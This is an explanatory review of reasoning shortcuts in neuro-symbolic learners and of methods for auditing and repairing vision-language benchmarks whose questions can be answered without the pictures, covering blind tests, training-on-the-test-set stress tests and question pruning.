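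The number of remappings that fit is 1 only if each answer follows from exactly one combination of concept values. A yes/no rule about two yes/no concepts can't meet this condition, because it has four combinations and only two answers. The number grows quickly with more concepts. If the task is to say whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd or even, four combinations lead to each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit.

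This count covers only networks that assign all their probability to one combination, but a network can also divide it among several. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a theorem for systems such as DeepProbLog, which become less certain of an answer when the network divides its probability between combinations that give different answers. By this theorem, if the image determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and the count includes no shortcuts, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts.

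The counts show only what a network could learn, so Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained systems to see what they did learn. They used the three-bit task and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They tested DeepProbLog, systems trained with the semantic loss, which penalizes concepts and answers that contradict the rule, and logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For each type, the researchers collected 30 trained systems that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of them had learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and between 83% and 100% had done so on addition.

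None of the systems learned a shortcut when the researchers made them classify each bit or digit separately. A network that processes both digits together can output 1 and 4 whenever it is given 2 and 3, because the sum is still 5. Processing the digits separately prevents this, because the network must then label a 2 the same way in every sum, including 2 + 2 = 4.

According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, a proof by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth generalizes this point. If one network reads every item separately, the labels can identify the concepts as long as each concept gives a different answer when every item shows that same concept. Addition meets this condition because *d* + *d* is different for every digit. The odd-or-even task meets it with three bits, since 0, 0, 0 is even and 1, 1, 1 is odd. It doesn't with two bits, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 are both even, and a network can swap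 0 and 1 without changing any answer. The training data must also include such repeats. Pairs that sum to 3 never include one, because no digit added to itself makes 3.

### Symmetries in the rule

Takemura and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that leave the rule's answers the same. For example, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" in "pedestrian or red light" doesn't change the driving rule's answers, so those answers can't be used to tell the two concepts apart.

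Rules about sameness let a network misname concepts in especially many ways and still answer correctly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a task called CLE4EVR, with CLEVR-like scenes of objects in ten shapes and ten colours. The answer is "yes" if at least two objects have the same shape and the same colour. A network can rename the colours without changing which objects match, as long as each colour gets a different name. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to name the colours and as many ways to name the shapes, so about 13 trillion combinations give the correct answer for every scene.

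Another of their tasks, Kand-Logic, lets a network confuse one whole attribute with another. Each example has several pictures of three objects, and each object is a square, triangle or circle in red, yellow or blue. The answer is "yes" if the pictures all have the same number of objects with matching colours, or the same number with matching shapes. The rule is the same for colour and shape, so a network can report colours as shapes and shapes as colours and still answer correctly. Reading each object separately would not prevent this, because both attributes belong to the same object.

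Checking only whether pairs of concepts can be swapped can miss symmetries that involve three or more. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2, where the only constraints are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 coming after 2. The readings 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 all fit. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one doesn't. Labelling one symbol would be enough to determine the other two.

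Some shortcuts are not symmetries of this kind. The network that reports only a red light whenever the car has to stop merges several scenes into one, so renaming its outputs could not recover the true concepts.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the system is for. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues accept that shortcuts are harmless if people need only correct answers to the original task. A network that consistently labels red objects as blue will do perfectly well at CLE4EVR, but it will fail when someone uses it to pick out red objects or relies on its concepts to explain an answer.

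### Adding concept labels

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits in training, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. An even pair can have the same sum as an odd pair (4 + 8 = 5 + 7), so a network can learn to read even digits as odd and odd digits as even. The systems read each digit separately, but that did not prevent this error.

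The table shows each system's F1 score for identifying the digits, which combines how often a reported digit is right with how often the system finds the digits that are there. The researchers combined the labels with two other remedies. One encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. The other, reconstruction, requires that a second network be able to redraw the image from the reported digits and a description of the handwriting.

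| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Some digit labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Equal use of digits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Digit labels and equal use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

With only sums to learn from, the systems got almost every digit wrong, far worse than guessing. Yet their F1 scores for the sums were 85% to 99%. One would expect this from systems that had swapped the odd and even digits. Reconstruction didn't help because it only stops a network from merging different digits. In the three-bit task, it reduces the number of remappings that fit from 65,536 to 576, but all the one-to-one swaps remain.

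The researchers chose each system's settings by its accuracy on the sums, as is common in this field. This may have made the remedies look less effective, because accuracy on the sums hardly depends on whether the system identifies the digits correctly.

Concept labels also helped DeepProbLog learn the concepts in BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without the labels, it scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. With them, its concept score rose to 60.5%, but its action score fell to 68.2%. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3% on the concepts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult scenes and faulty labels. The 21-point improvement is therefore a better estimate of the effect of shortcuts than the full gap between 39.4% and 100%.

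Vision-language models could supply the labels cheaply, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that these models misidentify even basic concepts, as Wüst and colleagues found with Bongard's drawings. The system would then learn to repeat those mistakes.

### Training on several tasks

Training a system on a second task can rule out wrong concepts that fit the first. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained the same three systems to give the sum, the product or both for a few pairs of digits. The systems' concept scores were about 0% with the sum alone, 38% to 78% with the product alone, and 98% to 100% with both.

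The sum and product of two numbers determine what the numbers are, but not which is which. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues write that the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 allow only the correct reading if the network has to give both the sum and the product. This is a mistake, because a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gets 9 and 20. Adding the pair 4, 3 would solve the problem, because the network would have to read 4 as either 4 or 5 to get the first pair right and as either 4 or 3 to get the new one right, so it could only read it as 4.

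Other tasks help less. Asking a network for both the sum and whether the left digit is larger would rule out some misreadings of the same two pairs. But the network could still read 4, 5 as 3, 6 and 3, 2 as 4, 1, because the sums and comparisons would still be right.

### Learning from one example of each concept

Prototypes make better use of a small number of labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The network assigns a new image with point *z* to concept *k* with a probability proportional to

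exp(−‖*z* − *m*ₖ‖²),

where *m*ₖ is the prototype, so the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. An unlabelled 4 will usually land near the labelled 4. To read it as a 5, the network would have to place it closer to the labelled 5, which looks quite different.

With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic.

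Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, also used one labelled example per concept, along with altered copies of it. One of their tasks shows a four-by-four Sudoku board filled with handwritten digits and asks whether it is valid. A valid board stays valid if its four digits are consistently swapped for one another, so knowing whether boards are valid isn't enough to tell which digit is which. A method without prototypes identified 32% of the digits correctly, not much better than guessing, while their method identified 99%. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the figures were 27% and 96%.

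These results depend on images of the same concept looking alike, as images of the same handwritten digit do. Pedestrians and traffic lights vary much more and often appear together. In a comparison of remedies by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

### CLEVR-Hans

If a system also has to learn the rule, it can name every concept correctly and still rely on a false cue. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, created CLEVR-Hans to test for this. The images are CLEVR scenes, and the solver assigns each one to a class. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

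- A large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in the test.
- A small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training but can be metal or rubber in the test.
- A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no false cue.

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images keep the false cues, so a large drop in accuracy from validation to test suggests that the solver relied on those cues. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with false cues.

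Stammer and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a neuro-symbolic system. The part of the neuro-symbolic system that identifies objects' properties had already been trained on labelled CLEVR scenes, so its concepts were mostly right. A second network had to learn the class rules from those properties. The researchers also trained both systems with feedback on which objects the convolutional network should focus on and which properties the neuro-symbolic system should use.

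| Solver | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, feedback on objects | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic system, feedback on properties | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

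Guiding the convolutional network to the relevant parts of the image made almost no difference on CLEVR-Hans3. The false cue in the first class is the colour of a cube that the network needs to detect anyway. A map of the important parts of the image can't show whether the network is using the cube's shape or its colour.

Feedback on properties avoids this ambiguity, but it amounted to giving the system the correct class rules, so the 91.3% doesn't measure what the system could have learned from the images alone. The researchers also tried a single instruction never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but removing one false cue evidently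 disrupted other things the system had learned.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues distinguish this failure from a reasoning shortcut because it can happen even when the concepts are good. A fixed, correct rule should prevent it. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) tested a system that received the class rules as logic programs and had learned its concepts from CLEVR scenes that lacked the false cues. The system scored above 98% on every part of CLEVR-Hans3, including the test set, and above 92% on CLEVR-Hans7.

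## Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts and repairing it

The false cues in CLEVR-Hans were easy to test for because its designers had planted them. In most benchmarks the shortcuts are accidental, and someone has to find them before deciding which questions to keep. The usual first check is a blind test, in which a model tries to answer the questions without the pictures.

### Blind scores on current benchmarks

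In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times from its text alone. They got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. The researchers then removed every question with an average blind score above 50%, or above 80% if it was a yes/no question. This removed 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total.

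They then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the picture, and then questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained after all three steps. Across 27 models, the average score on expert knowledge fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, while the average on visual logic, the group closest to abstract visual reasoning, fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. These drops don't measure how much the wording revealed the answers, because removing easy questions lowers scores even if the wording reveals nothing.

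*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on 522 questions about photographs and videos. The questions, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, are meant to be easy for people, and models answer in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the photo or video and 6.6% without it. In three attempts at each question without the photo or video, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once but only four every time.

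Many of the questions the model passed had two possible answers, such as whether a rower went in front of a boat or behind it. If all 67 questions had been coin flips, about one in seven, or nine or ten, would have come up right three times. A model that had found a reliable clue in the wording would pass the same questions repeatedly, so passing four questions three times is no sign of a leak. However, in the blind test the model was instructed not to guess if it lacked information, which probably lowered its score.

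### Why blind scores are hard to read

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the pictures removed. On all three, the model scored lower when they told it that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the picture out without mentioning it. Benchmark designers often give the model these instructions when looking for questions that don't need a picture, so they may have missed some.

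When a question's picture is removed and the prompt doesn't say so, models often describe a picture that doesn't exist and answer from that description. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the pictures across six benchmarks. This measure overstates how well models can answer without the pictures, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scored 70% with the pictures and guessed without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its normal accuracy.

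Comparing a model's accuracy with and without pictures is fairer after subtracting the chance score. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with options A to E, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the pictures and 43.8% without them. It kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its margin over the 20% expected from guessing, which is still a large share to keep without seeing the pictures.

Chance also affects audits of single questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the picture. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average score was the same with and without the picture. The researchers then shuffled the no-picture scores across questions, and 17.0% still matched, so only the remaining 3.2 points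 are evidence that the picture made no difference.

Even a genuine match doesn't show that the text was enough. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the picture, so the picture may have been necessary but too hard for them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that three models scored 0% on one task with or without the images. It also reports a clear leak in a volume task with five answer options in a fixed layout, where Gemma4-31B scored 100% without seeing an image.

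Refusals lower blind scores. In the MMStar audit, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the blind questions, compared with 10.3% of the normal ones. A blind score near zero can therefore mean either that the wording contains no clues to the answer or that the model refused to guess.

### Training on the test set

A blind test shows what a model can already answer without the picture, but not what it could learn to answer without it. This matters because developers often train models on questions similar to those in a benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the difference with VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about sizes, distances and layouts in videos of rooms.

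Training the model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates raised its score on the benchmark from 36.7% to 57.1%. Its score without the videos rose almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from better spatial reasoning.

The model could have learned many patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench, a similar benchmark with still images, has questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mention one.

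Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a model can gain from such patterns:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the text and right answers of four folds, without the pictures.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the right option. On a question with a numerical answer, the model gets more credit the closer its answer is.
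4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model for each of the other folds.

Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it, so memorising individual answers doesn't help. Let *s*(*x*) be this score for question *x*, and *s*₀(*x*) the score of the same language model before training. For a benchmark with *N* questions, the gain is

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*)).

An untrained model might give each of four possible counts a probability of 25%. After training on four folds in which "2" is the answer 55% of the time, it might give "2" a probability of 55%. The gain in the correct answer's probability is then 30 points on held-out questions with the answer "2" and negative on the others. The average gain is positive because "2" is also common in the held-out fold.

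Training on the test set, normally cheating, is acceptable in an audit because the trained model is used only to assess the benchmark. Researchers could instead train on a separate set from the same generator, but most benchmarks for vision-language models don't include one, and a separate set might lack accidental patterns found in the published questions.

### Learned patterns and prior knowledge

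Brown and colleagues compared the results of Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, with the blind scores of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. VideoMME, the third benchmark in the table, is a general test of video understanding.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain in points | GPT-4o without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
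| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 | not tested |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 | 52.3% |

Comparing MMStar with VSI-Bench gives the best argument for the method. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to guessing, so the two benchmarks would look equally sound in a blind test. Training raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

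MMMU has the opposite weakness. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of them without the pictures. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied mostly on knowledge from its original training. Tests of three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision support this conclusion. Without visual input, the larger versions scored higher on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. This fits their explanation because larger language models usually contain more factual knowledge, but size gives them no obvious help in predicting how often a particular benchmark's answer is "2".

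A designer can remove a learned pattern by evening out the answers, but a model can still answer a question about a well-known fact without seeing the image, however common the answer is. A model may also know the test questions themselves. MMMU is public, and Asadi and colleagues found that just naming a dataset in the prompt significantly raised models' blind accuracy.

The −0.7 result for MMMU is uncertain, because the gain was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities. Qwen2-7B also had fewer than 700 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench, so it had less chance to find a pattern. CV-Bench's gain is also uncertain, varying from about 13 to 18 points across repeated tests.

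If questions about the same room fall into different folds, the model might learn facts about that room instead of patterns across the benchmark. Keeping each room's questions in one fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so such facts explain little of the gain.

The researchers also used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find out which patterns matter. Its inputs were simple features, such as the average size of each kind of object in the other folds. On questions about size, the forest relied almost entirely on that average and scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on common answers.

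The longest side of a dishwasher in VSI-Bench averages 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so the average is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so the video is much more useful for them. Designers could drop the dishwashers or look for some of more unusual sizes. A model might also know how big dishwashers are without any training on VSI-Bench, which makes it hard to separate patterns in the benchmark from general knowledge.

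Asadi and colleagues used a similar method on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays that has its own training set. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions. On new questions, still without the X-rays, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Pruning and the comparison with random removal

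Designers can also use the score *s*(*x*) to choose which questions to remove. Brown and colleagues' method, Iterative Bias Pruning, adapts an earlier algorithm called AFLite. The method scores every question, removes a batch of the highest-scoring ones, then trains and scores again on the rest. It stops after removing a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

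Scoring again after each batch matters because removing questions changes the patterns in those that remain. Suppose the answers to 100 counting questions are "2" (60), "3" (30) and "1" (10). If a program removes 50 of the "2" questions at once, "3" becomes the answer to 30 of the remaining 50, and always answering "3" is right 60% of the time, just as always answering "2" was before. Smaller batches let the program detect the change.

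Blind scores will almost certainly fall after such pruning, because it removes the questions that are easiest for a blind model. Brown and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between a model's scores with and without vision. They compare how this gap changes after pruning with how it changes after removing the same number of questions at random, to test whether the choice of questions matters.

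They tried this on VSI-Bench with automated pruning and with hand-written filters for each type of question. One filter removed questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The table gives the gap for the version of LLaVA-Video-7B trained on VSI-Bench's templates.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Automated, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
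| Random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automated, same number of each type as the hand filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| Filters written by hand | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand filters worked best. They cut the model's score without the videos from 44.7% to 32.0% and its score with the videos from 57.1% to 48.7%, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing questions at random left the gap almost unchanged, so the improvement came from which questions were removed.

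But the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, including 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. This change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the wider gap, since automated pruning that removed as many questions of each type as the filters did produced a gap of only 14.5 or 14.7. However, it makes scores on the old and new versions incomparable, and Brown and colleagues released the smaller set as a separate benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased.

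The benefit also varied between models. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning. For five models with lower blind scores, the change ranged from −0.5 to 2.2 points, probably because they had not learned the patterns that were removed.

Some shortcuts remain in the smaller set. Training on VSI-Bench's templates still raises LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score on that set from 20.3% to 32.0%. The researchers did not run the stress test again after pruning, so they don't know how much a new model could learn from the remaining questions.

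As a check, they pruned 100 questions from MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the pruning did no better than random removal. This is expected if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but the check is weak because the same model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

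There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. Of the 1,132 questions that the language model or the random forest removed from VSI-Bench, both removed only 68.

### Removing every question a model gets right blind

Asadi and colleagues use a simpler procedure, B-Clean. They run a blind test on the models they want to compare and remove every question that any of the models got right. With three models, this removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

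Many of the questions B-Clean removes may be good. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would remove about half of a benchmark that had no leaks. Asking each question several times, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

The procedure also distorts the scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA before the removal and 15.4% after it, below the 20% expected from guessing. The removal left only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the picture. If it gives the same answer when it can't make out the picture, it will always be wrong, whereas on the full benchmark it would sometimes be right. The 15.4% therefore understates how well it uses the pictures. Asadi and colleagues accept that these scores can only be used to compare the models used in the removal.

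### Repairing questions instead of deleting them

Designers can often keep a question by changing its answer options or its text. Balancing the options fixed RAVEN without discarding any puzzles. Designers can also move questions between the training and test sets instead of deleting them, as in VQA-CP.

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, combined several repairs while building PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language. The team rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the picture. They also showed models the picture and the answer options but not the question. If the models did well on a question this way, reviewers looked for better distractors, added more options or asked for a written answer instead.

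The second check revealed a leak that a blind test can't detect. Suppose a photograph shows a plate of dumplings, and only one of the four options is a kind of dumpling. A model can pick that option without using the question, which could be about the dish's name, its region or the holiday when people eat it.

The repairs didn't fully remove this leak. The researchers gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if a model chose the right answer in every rotation of the options, so random guessing would score less than 1%. The table shows the results for three of the models.

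| Model | Everything | Without the picture | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 24.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 4.4% | 53.0% |

Removing the question lowered these models' scores by only 8 to 15 points, much less than removing the photograph did. The models still had to recognise what was in the photograph, which is part of what the benchmark tests, but most of their right answers are weak evidence that they understood the question.

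### Shortcuts in the pictures

Pictures alone can reveal answers. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) audited benchmarks that test whether models decline to answer when a picture lacks the necessary information. For each benchmark, the researchers trained one small network on features of the text alone and another on features of the image alone, then scored both on held-out questions. On a benchmark called MM-UPD, the text-only network correctly classified questions as answerable or unanswerable 90% of the time.

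On another benchmark, TUBench, the text-only network got 69% right overall, and the image-only network was right more than 99% of the time on one group of questions. The designers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a model could learn to decline whenever it saw an empty cell, without checking whether the question was about that cell.

He and Chen built a new benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs and removed the questions whose wording was most predictable. Their two networks scored about 48% on it, no better than guessing. However, the filtering and the final check used text features from the same model, so a network with different features might still find a pattern.

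A question about several pictures can sometimes be answered by a shortcut, using only one of them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, audited 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks, using two strong models and a person to settle disagreements. A single picture was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. A blind test would have missed most of these shortcuts because it removes all the pictures.

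They then tested 23 other models with all the pictures, with one picture and with none, replacing hidden pictures with plain grey. From the accuracy *A* in each condition, they calculated the share of the pictures' benefit that one picture provides:

ρ = (*A*(one) − *A*(none)) / (*A*(all) − *A*(none)).

If a model scores 30% with no pictures, 60% with one and 70% with all of them, ρ is (60 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 0.75. The median ρ was 0.78 on a sample of the questions the audit removed and 0.18 on a sample of those it kept. The audit had therefore found questions that other models could also answer from one picture.

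The models also seemed to rely on a single picture on questions that required more than one. For three models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers on the questions the audit kept matched an answer the same model gave when it saw just one picture. A wrong option picked at random would have matched about half the time.

Cho and colleagues rewrote 1,406 questions so that each answer option combined evidence from different pictures. Human reviewers answered 94% of the new questions correctly before seeing the official answer, and judged that 98% needed more than one picture.

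### What withholding part of the input cannot reveal

An audit can show that a shortcut exists without showing that models use it. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The wording strongly favours "gray", but the photograph also shows the colour, and a model might well use the photograph. The same question would be a better test if the sidewalk were red.

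Their method estimates how likely a typical model is to answer each question correctly with the picture alone (*p*ᵥ), with the text alone (*p*ₜ) and with both (*p*ᵥₜ). The value of combining the two is

*p*ᵥₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ).

If a model would answer correctly 80% of the time from the text alone and 90% with both text and picture, the value of combining them is at most 10 points. Such estimates depend on which models are used. If they all read graphs badly, a question that needs both the graph and the text will seem to gain nothing from combining them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use an estimate based on the content of each question and its answer. They report that the combined method matched human judgements of what a question requires better than the six methods they compared it with.

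None of these audits can detect a shortcut that uses the picture and the question together, a limit that Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their own test. The audits would miss a model that recognises a parrot and recalls how many legs parrots have instead of counting the legs shown, so designers also need altered pictures like those in *CounterCount*.
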